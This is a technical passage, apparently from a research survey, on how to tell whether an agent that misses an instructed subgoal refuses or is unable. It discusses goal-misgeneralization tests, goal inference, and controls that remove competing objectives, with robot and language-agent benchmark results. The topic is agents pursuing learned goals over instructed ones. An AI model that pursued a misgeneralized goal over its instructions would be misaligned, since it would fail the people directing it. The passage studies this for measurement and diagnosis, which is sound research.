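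If the agent was pursuing either the corner or the side branch, the run is overwhelming evidence that its goal was the corner. But a reflex to keep going straight explains the agent's path down a straight corridor almost as well as a goal does. A route with several turns would better distinguish a goal from that reflex.

Langosco and colleagues used this test in their definition of goal misgeneralization. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and the agent mixture fits its runs better, on average, than the device mixture. They checked the definition on four kinds of run in a 20-by-20 grid. The table gives the negative logarithm of each mixture, so a lower number means a better fit.

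| Kind of run | Agent mixture | Device mixture | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal where it was in training, run reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, run goes to the old position (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, run wanders (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, run reaches it | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For goal misgeneralization, the difference of 15.9 means that the agent mixture makes the run about eight million times as probable as the device mixture does. For the capability failure, the device mixture fits slightly better, but the test compares only these two mixtures. Neither explained the wandering any better than chance, since choosing each of 50 moves at random from four options would score 50 × ln 4 ≈ 69.

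These results come from easy cases, in which Langosco and colleagues scripted the runs instead of taking them from trained networks. They also acknowledge that the weights for the possible goals are hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

Off-path subgoals are also harder to judge because an agent may change course partway. Orseau and colleagues tested a run that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When the goal had to stay fixed, the device description fitted better, scoring 64.5 against 92.1 for the agent description (lower is better). When the goal could change, the agent description scored 30.3 and fitted much better than the device description. Langosco and colleagues did not allow for changes of goal, so under their version of the test, an agent that starts down the side branch and then returns to the corner could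 count as a device even if it walked both stretches competently.

A device result does not prove inability either. An agent that can reach the subgoal may fail because a habit overrides the instruction, and a habit is the kind of fixed response that the device mixture describes.

### Competent failure without the ability

Even if the test gives a probability of 0.9999 to a run that passes the junction and ends at the corner, the agent may be unable to reach the side branch. All its training targets lay along the corridor, so the coordinates of a side-branch square may have no useful effect on its network. It would then fall back on the moves it has practised most, which lead to the corner. Its walk would be goal-directed and skilful, but closing off the corner would not get it to the subgoal.

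This fallback objection applies to the table above. The scripted policy behind the goal misgeneralization runs always takes the shortest path to one fixed square, wherever it starts and wherever the goal is. It would miss the moved goal even if no other goal competed with it, so its failure is an inability by the definition used here. Langosco and colleagues raise a similar possibility for CoinRun, that the agent might not recognise the coin in a new position. Zhao makes a related point about agents that plan by setting themselves targets. Judging whether a target is reachable takes skill, and an agent that does this badly can end up pursuing a bad target.

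Before attributing low reward to a wrong goal, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores the same runs by the goal that the policies seem to have pursued instead. The policies scored well on that goal whenever they scored badly on the intended one, so they had not simply broken down in the new levels. But this does not show that they were able to reach the intended target.

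One way to close the gap is to measure ability separately. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's actual performance with what its known capabilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual − baseline) / (achievable − baseline).

The baseline is the performance of a policy that uses none of its capabilities, and "achievable" is the performance of one that uses them fully. An agent that does everything its skills allow scores 1, even if it fails the task. A score above 1 means that its skills were underestimated. For the subgoal, a score near 0 suggests refusal and a score near 1 suggests inability, but we can't work out "achievable" from the failed run alone.

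The ratio also breaks down when the subgoal is entirely out of reach, because the achievable and baseline scores are then equal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a similar problem for a measure of how well a goal predicts behaviour. On that measure, a mouse in a grid with no cheese scores zero however hard it searches, because all its choices are worth the same.

### Runs that fail while trying

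A failed run gives better evidence of inability when the agent's moves make sense only as an attempt at the subgoal. Standard methods for inferring goals handle such runs poorly because they assume that the agent acts almost optimally apart from random slips. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead assume that the agent plans a limited distance ahead, carries out that partial plan and then plans again. Such an agent can pursue a sensible goal and still reach a dead end because it didn't plan far enough ahead.

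Their method simulates many such planners for each candidate goal and gives more weight to the goals whose simulated plans match the observed moves. In one example, an agent in a maze of locked doors wants a blue gem. Each key opens only one door, and the agent needs two more keys, but it uses its first key on the nearest door and gets stuck. The method discards the red gem when the agent walks past the door that leads to it, and settles on the blue gem when the agent unlocks the first door on the way there, even though the agent never gets the gem.

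In mazes of this kind with three possible gems, the method ranked the true goal first in 74% of cases after a quarter of the run, while guessing would be right a third of the time. Tan and colleagues also asked eight people to judge the goals behind ten runs, six of which were inefficient or failed. The method's estimates correlated with people's judgments at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a standard method's estimates.

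These results depend on a list of three to twenty possible goals and a model of how the agent plans, both supplied by the experimenters. In a block-stacking task, accuracy fell to 43% when the agents searched for plans much more crudely than the method assumed, partly because they behaved so erratically. A trained network might not plan at all. Still, if an agent turns into the side branch, passes several openings back to the corridor and ends in the wrong pocket, that is good evidence that the instruction governed its route.

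### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

Every method so far assumes something about how an agent turns its goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without such an assumption the inference has no unique answer. They treat a policy π as the output of a planner p applied to a reward function R:

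π = p(R).

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π, because a planner can return π regardless of the reward.

At least three combinations of planning and values fit the agent's walk to the corner. The agent may plan well and value the corner. It may value being anywhere but the corner and plan so badly that it always picks the worst move. Or it may value nothing and have a fixed response to each square.

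Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. A short program can turn any planner-reward pair into the policy it produces, and another short program can turn that policy into the pair with fixed responses. The fixed-response pair is therefore always about as simple as the simplest pair. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds little length, so simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite. More observation doesn't help either, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy.

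They argue that the observer needs a "normative assumption" about which rewards are plausible or what counts as roughly rational. They were writing about inferring human preferences, and they warn that someone who fails to achieve an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail. The mathematics applies equally to a trained agent.

The result weakens the distinction between refusal and inability less than it may seem to. An experimenter can test whether an agent reaches a subgoal when nothing competes with it, without knowing what the agent values, because this is a fact about the agent's policy. But the experimenter still has to assume what competes with the subgoal, and a reasonable guess can be wrong, as it was with the permeable wall.

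### When the same failure keeps recurring

Repeating the run from the same start shows whether the agent fails in the same way each time. It is tempting to read consistent failure as a sign of a goal and scattered failure as a sign of confusion. The split into bias and variance in the *Hot Mess* paper puts numbers on this idea:

error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues generally sampled at least 30 answers per question and reported the share of error due to variance. For coding tasks, they recorded which tests each attempt passed and measured how far the results were from passing every test.

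The same arithmetic works for the maze. Each run becomes a list with a 1 for the square where the agent stopped and a 0 for every other square. Bias² is the squared distance between the average list and the list for the subgoal, and variance is the average squared distance between each run's list and the average list. The three agents below all reach the subgoal in 20% of runs.

| Where the other 80% of runs end | Bias² | Variance | Share due to variance |
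|---|---|---|---|
| All at the corner | 1.28 | 0.32 | 20% |
| All at the same wall in the side branch | 1.28 | 0.32 | 20% |
| Spread evenly over eight squares | 0.72 | 0.88 | 55% |

The measure separates the agent whose failures are scattered from the other two. But it gives the same result for the agent that goes to the corner and the agent that always gets stuck at one wall, and only the first looks like a refusal. Inconsistency doesn't prove inability either, since all the variance of the agent that goes to the corner comes from switching between two destinations it can reach.

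One of Hägele and colleagues' own experiments contains a consistent failure that is plainly an inability, since the networks were trained to pursue only one objective. Networks of several sizes were trained to imitate each step of an algorithm that moves towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. After a certain number of steps, the smaller networks could no longer follow the correct path and stagnated, which reduced their variance.

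*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique posted online, uses this experiment to argue that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a lack of propensity. It adds that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the “Hot Mess” paper, accepted the point about the broken model but questioned the distinction, since a lack of ability could itself cause a propensity. That is true if "propensity" means only a tendency to behave in a certain way, but someone choosing a remedy needs to know what causes the tendency. Another member of the team suggested a narrower name for the measure, "cross-sample error-consistency", which implies nothing about goals.

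If the policy and the simulator are both deterministic, all runs from the same starting square are identical, so their variance is zero whatever caused the failure. Varying the starting square makes the runs differ somewhat, but an agent that can't use the instruction may still end at the corner from every square.

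## How is the same subgoal tested without the conflict?

An agent that walks to the corner instead of its side-branch subgoal may be drawn to the corner, or it may be unable to use the subgoal's coordinates. The most direct test is to give it the same subgoal with nothing competing for its actions. If it arrives, it had the skill and the conflict caused the earlier failures. If it still fails, the conflict was not the main obstacle.

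The test is easiest when the learned terminal objective is tied to an object. In a variant of the maze, a gem is usually at the end of the corridor but sometimes partway along it, and the agent has learned to go wherever the gem is. A tester can remove or move the gem but not a corner, so objectives tied to a place need other methods.

### Checking that the subgoal is reachable

Before running the agent, the tester should confirm that some sequence of moves reaches the subgoal within the step limit. In a grid, a planner can do this by searching for the shortest route. Arghal and colleagues used the A* search algorithm and allowed their language model 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest route needed, to cut off runs in which the model was stuck moving back and forth. If the side-branch square is 20 steps from the start, the limit would be 30. A longer limit is also worth trying, in case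 the agent is competent but slow.

A planner that has the whole map can make a subgoal seem achievable when the agent couldn't reach it. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), a guide based on hundreds of tasks for software agents, requires the reference solution to work from the same information as the agent. If the maze agent sees only nearby squares, it may have to explore two dead ends before it finds the right path, and 30 steps could be too few even for a perfect explorer. The planner should then see only nearby squares too, so that it also has to explore.

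Bercovich also advises rerunning the reference solution after any repair to a task, because the repair can make the task impossible. Removing a conflict carries the same risk. For example, if the competing object is a key that also opens the side branch, the agent can't reach the subgoal without it.

No planner can search every route through ordinary computer programs, so people check whether the tasks given to agents are feasible. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), two people independently complete each task from start to finish, and the benchmark drops tasks that remain infeasible or ambiguous. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits about 300 computer tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals, which people labeled as feasible or infeasible. Some were infeasible because they called for a menu option that did not exist. Only the feasible subgoals count toward an agent's score.

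AI judges are not yet a good substitute for people in deciding whether a subgoal is feasible. On a 100-point measure of agreement with the feasibility labels, a second human scored 91.6 and the model GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 61.9. The model called subgoals infeasible 5.1% of the time, while people did so 15.3% of the time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the judgment is partly subjective, because an option hidden in an unopened submenu looks the same as one that doesn't exist. If a tester wrongly accepts an impossible subgoal, the agent will fail with and without the conflict, and its failure will look like inability even though no agent could have succeeded.

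Showing that a subgoal was feasible is also not enough to count a failure against an agent. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in a simulated workplace, sets five conditions, including that the agent could have known what behaviour was expected and that the run put it in the relevant situation. In the maze, an agent whose run ends before the junction never gets to choose between the gem and the side branch. The tester can avoid this problem by starting every run at the junction. Discarding the runs that end too soon would also discard the failures of an agent that gets lost early.

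### Three ways to remove the conflict

The subgoal, starting state, step limit and wording should stay the same, so that any change in the success rate comes from the conflict.

One way is to remove the final target of the agent's usual task. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this with vision-language-action models in simulated scenes from LIBERO, a widely used robotics benchmark. They gave the models feasible tasks other than the ones the models had learned in those scenes, such as picking up an object that had previously been part of the background. When they removed the object used in the learned task and repeated the instructions word for word, the average success rate doubled.

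The researchers ran each task 50 times and recorded whether the gripper touched the right object and whether the robot completed the task. A robot that touches the right object and then drops it has followed the instruction but lacks some of the skill the task requires.

Deleting the gem removes the conflict only if the gem itself attracts the agent. To check this, the tester can delete the gem and give the agent no subgoal. If the agent still walks to the end of the corridor, the place attracts it and the conflict remains. The CoinRun agent that Langosco and colleagues studied would fail this check, since it kept running to the right when no coin was visible.

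Another way is to leave the gem in the maze but put it beyond the subgoal, so that the route to the gem passes through the side-branch square. Arghal and colleagues built a grid like this, in which a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model collected the key it needed in every run.

The weakness of this arrangement is that an agent can succeed without using the instruction. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) calls a task valid if success on it is equivalent to having the ability it is meant to measure. This test does not meet that standard, because an agent that ignores the subgoal and chases the gem will cross the subgoal square anyway. Its arrival proves that it can walk down the side branch, but not that it can follow the coordinates there.

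The arrangement is still useful alongside deletion. If the agent reaches the square when the gem lies beyond it but fails when there is no gem, it can make the movements but probably can't use the instruction in that part of the maze. This is still an inability, but the remedy is to teach the agent what the coordinates mean there.

With language agents, the competing goal is often in the instruction, so the tester can leave it out. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation with tasks such as putting a heated mug on a side table. They collected 116 states, from 66 tasks, in which the agent was already at the destination, holding an object it still had to heat, cool or clean. Putting the mug down would take one action, while heating it would require a trip to the microwave.

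Each of six models chose its next action twice, once with the full goal and once with only "heat a mug". The history, current observation, available actions and number of remaining steps were the same both times. With the shorter goal, most of each model's probability moved to actions that led towards heating the mug.

Few controls hold as much constant as this one, but it measures only a single decision. A model that heads for the microwave may still fail to find it, so a full competence check would let the run continue until the mug was hot.

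Editing the instruction also can't remove an objective that the instruction never mentioned. When Fang and colleagues gave one of their robot policies an empty instruction, its grasps still centred on the object from the training task. The maze agent's tendency to move toward the gem also comes from training, so a tester has to change the maze rather than the wording.

### Mirrored and rotated layouts

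Even without a gem, an agent may do well or badly because of where the side branch is. If it tends to turn right at junctions, it will often enter a branch on the right and miss one on the left. In a test with only one layout, this habit could look like skill or a lack of it.

Arghal and colleagues tested for such biases with four changes that leave the difficulty the same. They reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it (swapping rows and columns), or exchanged the start and the goal. These changes kept the grid's size, wall density and shortest route length the same. They compared each of 300 grids with its transformed versions and found no significant difference in success or in the share of optimal moves.

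That result makes a large positional bias unlikely for their language model. It is weaker evidence against such a bias in an agent that learned from scratch in mazes with a single orientation, because a mirrored maze is new to that agent. If the agent does worse after reflection, the cause may be a turning habit or confusion at the unfamiliar picture. Reflecting only the side branch to the other side of the corridor changes less of the scene and tests the turning habit more directly.

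The tester should use the same mix of orientations with and without the conflict. Otherwise a turning habit could create or hide a difference between the two conditions.

### Crossing conflict with familiarity

Removing the conflict does not make the states any more familiar to the agent. In a two-by-two design, the agent attempts the same subgoal in familiar and unfamiliar states, each with and without the conflict.

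In the maze, this test could require a second side branch of the same shape. During training, the agent sometimes has to walk to the end of the second branch in mazes without a gem, but it never enters the original branch. The tester then gives the agent the end of each branch as a subgoal, with and without the gem present. If training is already over, the tester has to find subgoals that the agent happened to practise.

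Researchers can put an agent into unfamiliar states in several ways. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) distinguish states that an agent meets when it follows its own policy, states it could reach but doesn't, and valid states that no policy could reach from the usual start. They studied agents that play Amidar, a Pac-Man-like game in which the player earns points by covering each segment of a grid while avoiding enemies.

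To create states that the agent could reach but doesn't, they let a person or a different trained agent play for a while and then handed control to the agent, or they made the agent take 10 or 20 random actions. They created unreachable states by editing the game. They warn that another player's states may overlap with the agent's own. The maze has the same problem, because a few random steps from the junction will often leave the agent in the corridor.

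The table shows how to interpret the main patterns, where "high" and "low" refer to success rates.

| Familiar, no conflict | Familiar, conflict | Unfamiliar, no conflict | Unfamiliar, conflict | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | High | Low | Refusal in both kinds of state |
| High | High | Low | Low | Inability in unfamiliar states |
| High | High | High | Low | Refusal, but only in unfamiliar states |
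| High | Low | Low | Low | Refusal in familiar states, inability in unfamiliar ones |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | General inability, or a faulty test |

Testing only the off-path subgoal, with the conflict present, would give the same low result in all five rows. Adding just the no-conflict test in the unfamiliar branch would separate the first and third rows from the other three.

In the third row, the agent can reach the subgoal and usually obeys, but it goes for the gem instead when the surroundings are new. Perhaps the instruction has a weaker effect on the network there, and the agent reverts to its most practised behaviour. More practice in the unfamiliar branch might fix this, even though the failure is a refusal.

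In the fourth row's case, teaching the agent to walk the unfamiliar branch may not fix the failure. The first row suggests that the agent will still go to the gem once it has that skill.

An agent might also do better with the conflict than without it, which would suggest that removing the gem disrupted the agent in some other way.

When the results are less clear-cut, comparing differences between success rates can mislead. Under conflict, the success rate is q × r, where q is again the share of runs in which the instruction determines the route, and r is the chance of reaching the subgoal in those runs. Without the conflict, that share should be close to 1, so the success rate is about r. The difference is then about r × (1 − q), which depends on r as well as q.

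Suppose q = 0.2 in both branches, so that the gem is equally attractive in each. If r is 0.95 in the familiar branch, success falls 76 points, from 95% to 19%. If r is 0.5 in the unfamiliar branch, success falls 40 points, from 50% to 10%. The drop is smaller in the unfamiliar branch only because the agent succeeded less often there to begin with. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher rate is 0.2 in both branches, so it is the better measure of how much control the instruction has.

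### An invented example with two agents

The following numbers are invented. Two agents each receive the side-branch square as a subgoal in 100 runs with the gem at the end of the corridor and 100 runs without it.

| | Arrivals with conflict | Arrivals without conflict | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 | 71 | 59 points | about 48 to 70 |
| Agent B | 12 | 15 | 3 points | about −6 to 12 |

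With the conflict, the two agents look identical. The interval for the difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, each from n independent runs, is approximately

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

For Agent A, the square root is about 0.056, which gives 59 ± 11 points. The gem therefore has a large effect on Agent A, and most of the agent's failures under conflict are refusals. The instruction determines its route in about 0.12 / 0.71 ≈ 17% of runs. More training in walking the side branch would help it little while the gem is there.

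But Agent A also failed in 29 runs without the gem. These failures are not refusals, because nothing was competing with the subgoal. The agent may have taken a wrong turn, run out of steps or misread the coordinates.

Failures of this kind should also occur when the gem is present, so not all of the 88 failures under conflict are refusals. If q and r are independent, the 100 runs break down roughly as follows:

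- In 17 runs, the agent sets out for the subgoal. It arrives in 12 and gets lost in 5.
- In 83 runs, it goes for the gem. It would have reached the subgoal in 59 of these and failed anyway in the other 24.

The refusals are the 59 runs in which the agent could have arrived but went for the gem. The other 29 failures (5 + 24) would have happened anyway. The agent also walked to the gem in 24 of these, so counting every such walk in the recordings as a refusal would give 83 refusals instead of 59.

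Agent A succeeds 71% of the time without the conflict, with a 95% interval of about 62% to 80%, so it passes an ability threshold of 50% but probably not one of 80%. Simply labeling it "unable" under the stricter threshold would hide the fact that the gem accounts for about two-thirds of its failures under conflict.

Agent B fails in 85 of 100 runs when nothing competes for its actions, so its main problem is inability. The first step is to find out which skill is missing. The interval for the difference includes both zero and an effect of 12 points, so the test doesn't show that the gem has no influence.

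The test also provides little evidence of how obedient Agent B would be if it had the skill. Agent B arrives so rarely that even an agent that always went for the gem could lose only 15 points. The ratio of Agent B's success rates is 0.8, but with so few arrivals, the 95% interval for q runs from about 0.4 to the maximum of 1. For Agent A, the interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.3.

With fewer runs, only large effects are visible. Agent A's margin would widen to about 15 points with 50 runs per condition, the number Fang and colleagues used for each simulated task, and to about 35 points with 10, the number they ran per instruction on a physical robot.

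The tester can learn more from the same number of runs by pairing them, running each maze and starting square once with the gem and once without. If the agent and the simulator are both deterministic, the tester can also use each pair to classify an individual failure. A failure with the gem present is a refusal if the agent succeeds without the gem, and an inability if it fails both times.

### How the control can mislead

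The conclusion about Agent B would be wrong if removing the gem had made the maze harder for it. The conclusion about Agent A would be wrong if removing the gem had made the task easier for a reason unrelated to Agent A's attraction to the gem.

If the gem was present throughout training, a maze without one is itself out of distribution. Even small changes like this can greatly reduce performance. When Witty and colleagues marked a single segment of the Amidar grid as already covered, their agent's score fell by an order of magnitude, even though the level was slightly closer to completion. In a larger experiment with up to four segments filled in, the agent mostly stood still.

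The easiest remedy is to remove the gem and give the agent a target on the familiar corridor. If Agent B reaches that target in 95 of 100 runs, the missing gem alone doesn't disrupt it, and its 15 arrivals in the side branch are better evidence of inability. The tester can also replace the gem with an object that the agent has often seen but never pursued.

A remedy that takes more compute is to train a fresh agent in the altered scene, which shows how hard the scene is for an agent that is used to it. In Amidar, an agent trained with some segments already filled in earned 77% of what the original agent earned in the ordinary game. The original agent's collapse was therefore mostly due to unfamiliarity, not to the difficulty of the altered game.

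A low score from the fresh agent is harder to interpret. An agent trained with some of the enemies removed earned only 14% of the original agent's score. Fewer enemies should make the game easier, so this agent had probably just learned badly.

Taking an object away also makes the search easier, because fewer wrong objects remain. A robot that picks at random among three objects on a table will touch the right one a third of the time. With one wrong object removed, it will do so half the time, even though no object attracted it more than another. The removal may also clear a path for the arm.

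Replacing the training-task object with a neutral one of similar size solves both problems, because the number of choices and the obstacles stay the same. Alternatively, the tester can remove a different wrong object and leave the training-task object in place. If success rises as much as it does when the training-task object is removed, the robot benefited from the emptier table. If success rises only when the training-task object is removed, that object was attracting the robot.

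In a maze, the gem can also interfere if reaching it ends the run. An agent that wanders aimlessly will sometimes stumble on the gem and lose its remaining steps, so it will do better without the gem even if the gem doesn't attract it. To prevent this, runs with the gem should continue after the agent touches it, or runs without the gem should also end when the agent reaches the square where it used to be.

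Rearranging a maze to avoid the conflict may also move the subgoal closer to the start. Arghal and colleagues found that their model's share of optimal moves fell steadily as the distance to the goal grew, up to about 20 steps. When they held grid size and wall density constant, distance made a clear difference only in the larger grids. A shorter route could therefore produce a gap like Agent A's without any refusal.

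The tester can use the planner from the feasibility check to measure the shortest route in both arrangements, and keep only pairs whose routes are the same length. The number of walls and turns should also match, since a winding route of 20 steps is harder than a straight one.

In language tasks, removing a goal from the instruction usually shortens the task. Heating a mug takes fewer steps than heating it and putting it on a table, so the success rates for the two whole tasks are not comparable. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only the next action. In a test of whole runs, the tester could count how often the mug gets hot within the same number of steps under each instruction, whether or not it reaches the table.

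Testing an agent's competence is often easiest from its usual starting position, but success there may be weak evidence of competence in the states where the conflict arises. When Witty and colleagues started the Amidar player on a random free tile, their trained agent mostly stood still. The new positions were not especially difficult, since an agent trained with random starts earned 90% of the original agent's usual score.

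The remedy is to test the agent from the states in which it failed. In a simulator, the tester can save the state where the agent left the route to the subgoal during a run with the conflict, remove the gem and continue from there. For a language agent, the saved state has to include the conversation history as well as the environment. On a physical robot, someone can move the arm and the objects into roughly the same positions.

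Repeating this test from several points along a failed run also shows where the agent stops being able to reach the subgoal reliably. Agent A might reach it in 90 of 100 runs started at the junction, but in only 30 of 100 started four squares past it, where the agent would have to turn back. Its failure to turn at the junction would then be a refusal, while its failure to return afterwards would be mostly an inability.

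## What have tests without the conflict found?

Fang and colleagues removed the object of a robot's learned task, which comes close to testing an agent with and without the gem. Their test is part of LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that gives models new instructions in familiar simulated scenes. In most of these scenes, the models had practised only one task. In the removal test, 15 instructions directed the robot to objects that had previously been only background.

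Removing the competing object increased how often the gripper touched the requested object, from 39.0% to 64.4% on average, and how often the robot finished the task, from 20.0% to 40.0% on average. However, the three models behaved very differently.

| Model | Success on trained tasks | Contact, competitor present | Contact, competitor removed | Success, competitor present | Success, competitor removed |
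|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 6.8% | 31.9% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 70.9% | 92.7% | 34.4% | 51.1% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 39.3% | 68.5% | 24.4% | 54.4% |

Each task was run 50 times, so every figure in the last four columns is based on about 750 runs, and chance can't explain the gains. If the removal changed only the competition, the rise in success is the share of runs that were refusals. For π0.5, success rose by 30 percentage points from a failure rate of 76%, so refusals would make up about 40% of its failures. They would make up about 25% for π0 and 13% for OpenVLA-OFT.

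OpenVLA-OFT succeeded only 14.4% of the time when the old task was no longer possible. This is surprising because it seems the most prone of the three to refuse. When given the new instruction, it still completed the old task in 80.7% of runs, which would look like refusals in the recordings. Its low success rate without the old task implies that it would have failed most of those runs anyway.

The two scores also help locate the remaining failures. Once the competitor was gone, π0 touched the right object in 92.7% of runs but finished the task in only 51.1%. About 85% of its remaining failures therefore came after it touched the right object, which suggests trouble handling it. OpenVLA-OFT never touched the right object in about 80% of its remaining failures. More practice at grasping might therefore help π0 a good deal but OpenVLA-OFT very little.

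None of the models came near its score on trained tasks. Some of that gap must come from the task being unfamiliar, since the robots had not practised picking up these objects in these scenes. Removing an object also makes the scene less familiar and less cluttered. Runs with a different object removed would show how much either change matters, but Fang and colleagues report none.

They also tested π0.5 on a physical arm before adding their remedy, counterfactual action guidance. In most scenes, the robot had 20 demonstrations of one task and one demonstration each of two others. They ran each instruction ten times and recorded which object the robot went for.

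One scene had cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, which have the same shape and need the same grasp. The robot had trained mostly on Coke. When asked for Sprite or Fanta, it went for the correct can in 19 of 20 runs and picked it up in 12. Another scene had three identical cups, and the robot had trained mostly on the middle one. When asked for the left or right cup, it went to the middle cup in 15 of 20 runs and picked it up every time. In a third scene, the robot reached for a tube of Pringles in 8 of 10 runs but picked it up only twice.

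The cup results suggest refusal, and the Pringles results suggest inability. But the competing objects stayed on the table throughout, so the cup results are inconclusive. The robot may have been bad at reaching for the left cup, which it had practised only once.

### Tests that keep the movements familiar

The BeTTER benchmark addresses that doubt by using only movements the robot has already practised. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calls this "kinematic isolation". Every object and location in the test also appeared in training, and only the combination is new.

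In its coffee-making task, the robot has to take either a red object or a blue one, with one placed above the other. The instruction identifies the target by position or by colour. The table shows how often three models grasped the correct object when given familiar instructions in layouts that had not appeared with those instructions in training. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
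|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

Being-H0.5 tended to take the upper object whatever the instruction, much as the maze agent goes to its corner. GR00T-N1.6 followed position words perfectly but got colour words almost always wrong, so it was not simply ignoring them. The proposed explanation is that it had learned to treat "red" as an instruction to move down, because the red object was at the bottom in training. In the test, the red object was at the top.

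The robot can make the required movement, but this failure may still be an inability. If GR00T-N1.6 never learned that "red" refers to a colour, it can't follow the instruction in the new layout even when nothing competes with the instruction. Leaving the red object alone at the top and asking for it again could test this. If the robot still reached down, into empty space, it would have the wrong meaning for the word.

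π0.5 often came to a halt early in the run. One hypothesis is that the word pushed the arm down while the picture pushed it up, and the two cancelled out. If that is right, a conflict can produce a robot that just stands there, which in a recording looks like a robot that doesn't know what to do.

A second task changes the order of familiar steps. In training, the robot packed a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink. In the test, it had to pack fries and then a drink.

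| Model | Burger, then fries | Burger, then drink | Fries, then drink | Rough minimum expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 60% | 45% | 5% | 27% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 75% | 40% | 15% | 30% |
| Being-H0.5 | 65% | 40% | 0% | 26% |

The last column is calculated from the other results. A robot that completes burger-then-fries 60% of the time must manage the fries at least 60% of the time once it gets to them. If it also handles the drink at least 45% of the time, and both skills carry over to the new order, it should complete fries-then-drink in at least 0.60 × 0.45 = 27% of runs. π0.5 and Being-H0.5 fell far short. All the percentages are multiples of five, which suggests about 20 runs each. With so few runs, the shortfall for GR00T-N1.6 could be chance.

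The robots typically reached for the burger first, as they had at the start of every training run. This is good evidence of a habit, but not proof, because packing fries while the burger is still on the table is a new situation, even if the robots have made the same movement before. The missing control is a tray with no burger on it.

Another variation comes closer to having such a control. Training runs always began with two burgers on the table, and the robots packed one before the fries. When a test run began with one burger, the robots skipped it and went straight for the fries. In training, a single burger on the table had always meant that the first step was done. The instruction and the first subgoal were the same whether a run began with one burger or two, and the robots could carry out that subgoal when the misleading cue was absent. These failures are refusals by the standard set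 earlier for habits.

The most instructive result comes from a physical robot running π0.5, which was told to put all the fruits into a basket. In training, it had packed a lemon and then a mangosteen. When the lemon was missing from the scene, the robot packed the mangosteen correctly. When the lemon was already in the basket, the robot often froze, although the mangosteen still needed packing. The camera showed a half-finished task while the arm was in its starting position, a combination the robot had not seen in training. Its success when the lemon was missing shows that it could pack the mangosteen from its starting position, so it did not freeze because it lacked that skill. These are typical outcomes, reported without success rates.

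The same robot also shows why removing an object may not remove the conflict. When the mangosteen was missing, the arm packed the lemon and then closed its gripper where the mangosteen used to be. Some of the remaining failures in LIBERO-CF could have the same cause. A robot that reaches for a missing object is still following its old habit, but the removal test would count its failure as an inability.

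In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined what robots do instead of the requested task. They changed the instruction or the scene in 381 runs of π0.5 and labelled each run by what the robot did. In 52% it repeated the original task, and in 15% it carried out a different task from its training. In 27% it did what the changed situation required, or nearly did. The robot made no coherent movement in only 4% of runs. A second person labelled 117 of the runs and mostly agreed on which ones followed a familiar behaviour.

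These robots, too, may have fallen back on familiar behaviour because they couldn't use the instruction. When Chen, Hou and colleagues moved the target by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it. When they swapped the positions of two objects, the arm often went to the target's old position and took whatever was now there. In nine runs they made both changes, and each time the arm tracked the shifted object that was now in the target's old place. So the robots could locate objects and steer towards them, but failed to choose the right one.

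*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), which also blocks pathways inside the network, distinguishes two ways of making that choice badly. A scene shortcut sends the arm to the same place whatever the instruction, and an instruction shortcut sends it to wherever the requested object stood in training. OpenVLA-OFT took the scene shortcut when the scene stayed the same and the request changed, while π0 and π0.5 took the instruction shortcut. These results loosely fit the contact rates in the removal test. With the competitor present, OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in 6.8% of runs and π0 in 70.9%, but π0 touched it in only 6% to 20% of runs in the other three groups of LIBERO-CF tasks.

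### An easier subgoal in the same request

The closest experiment for language agents is the ALFWorld test by Liu and colleagues. It uses 116 states in which the agent could put down, for example, a mug that it still has to heat. The test covers six models. Three are "decision models", which choose from a list of options and give each one a probability, without writing text. The other three are general language models answering the same question.

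All six had trouble with the order of steps when they carried out whole tasks. JEV, a decision model from TypeSafe AI, completed 70.8% of tasks that involved putting away two objects in either order, but 14.7% of tasks in which it had to clean, heat or cool an object before putting it down.

The paired test compares JEV's choices with the full goal and with the placement left out. The table gives the average share of probability that JEV assigned to each kind of action at the moment of choice in each case.

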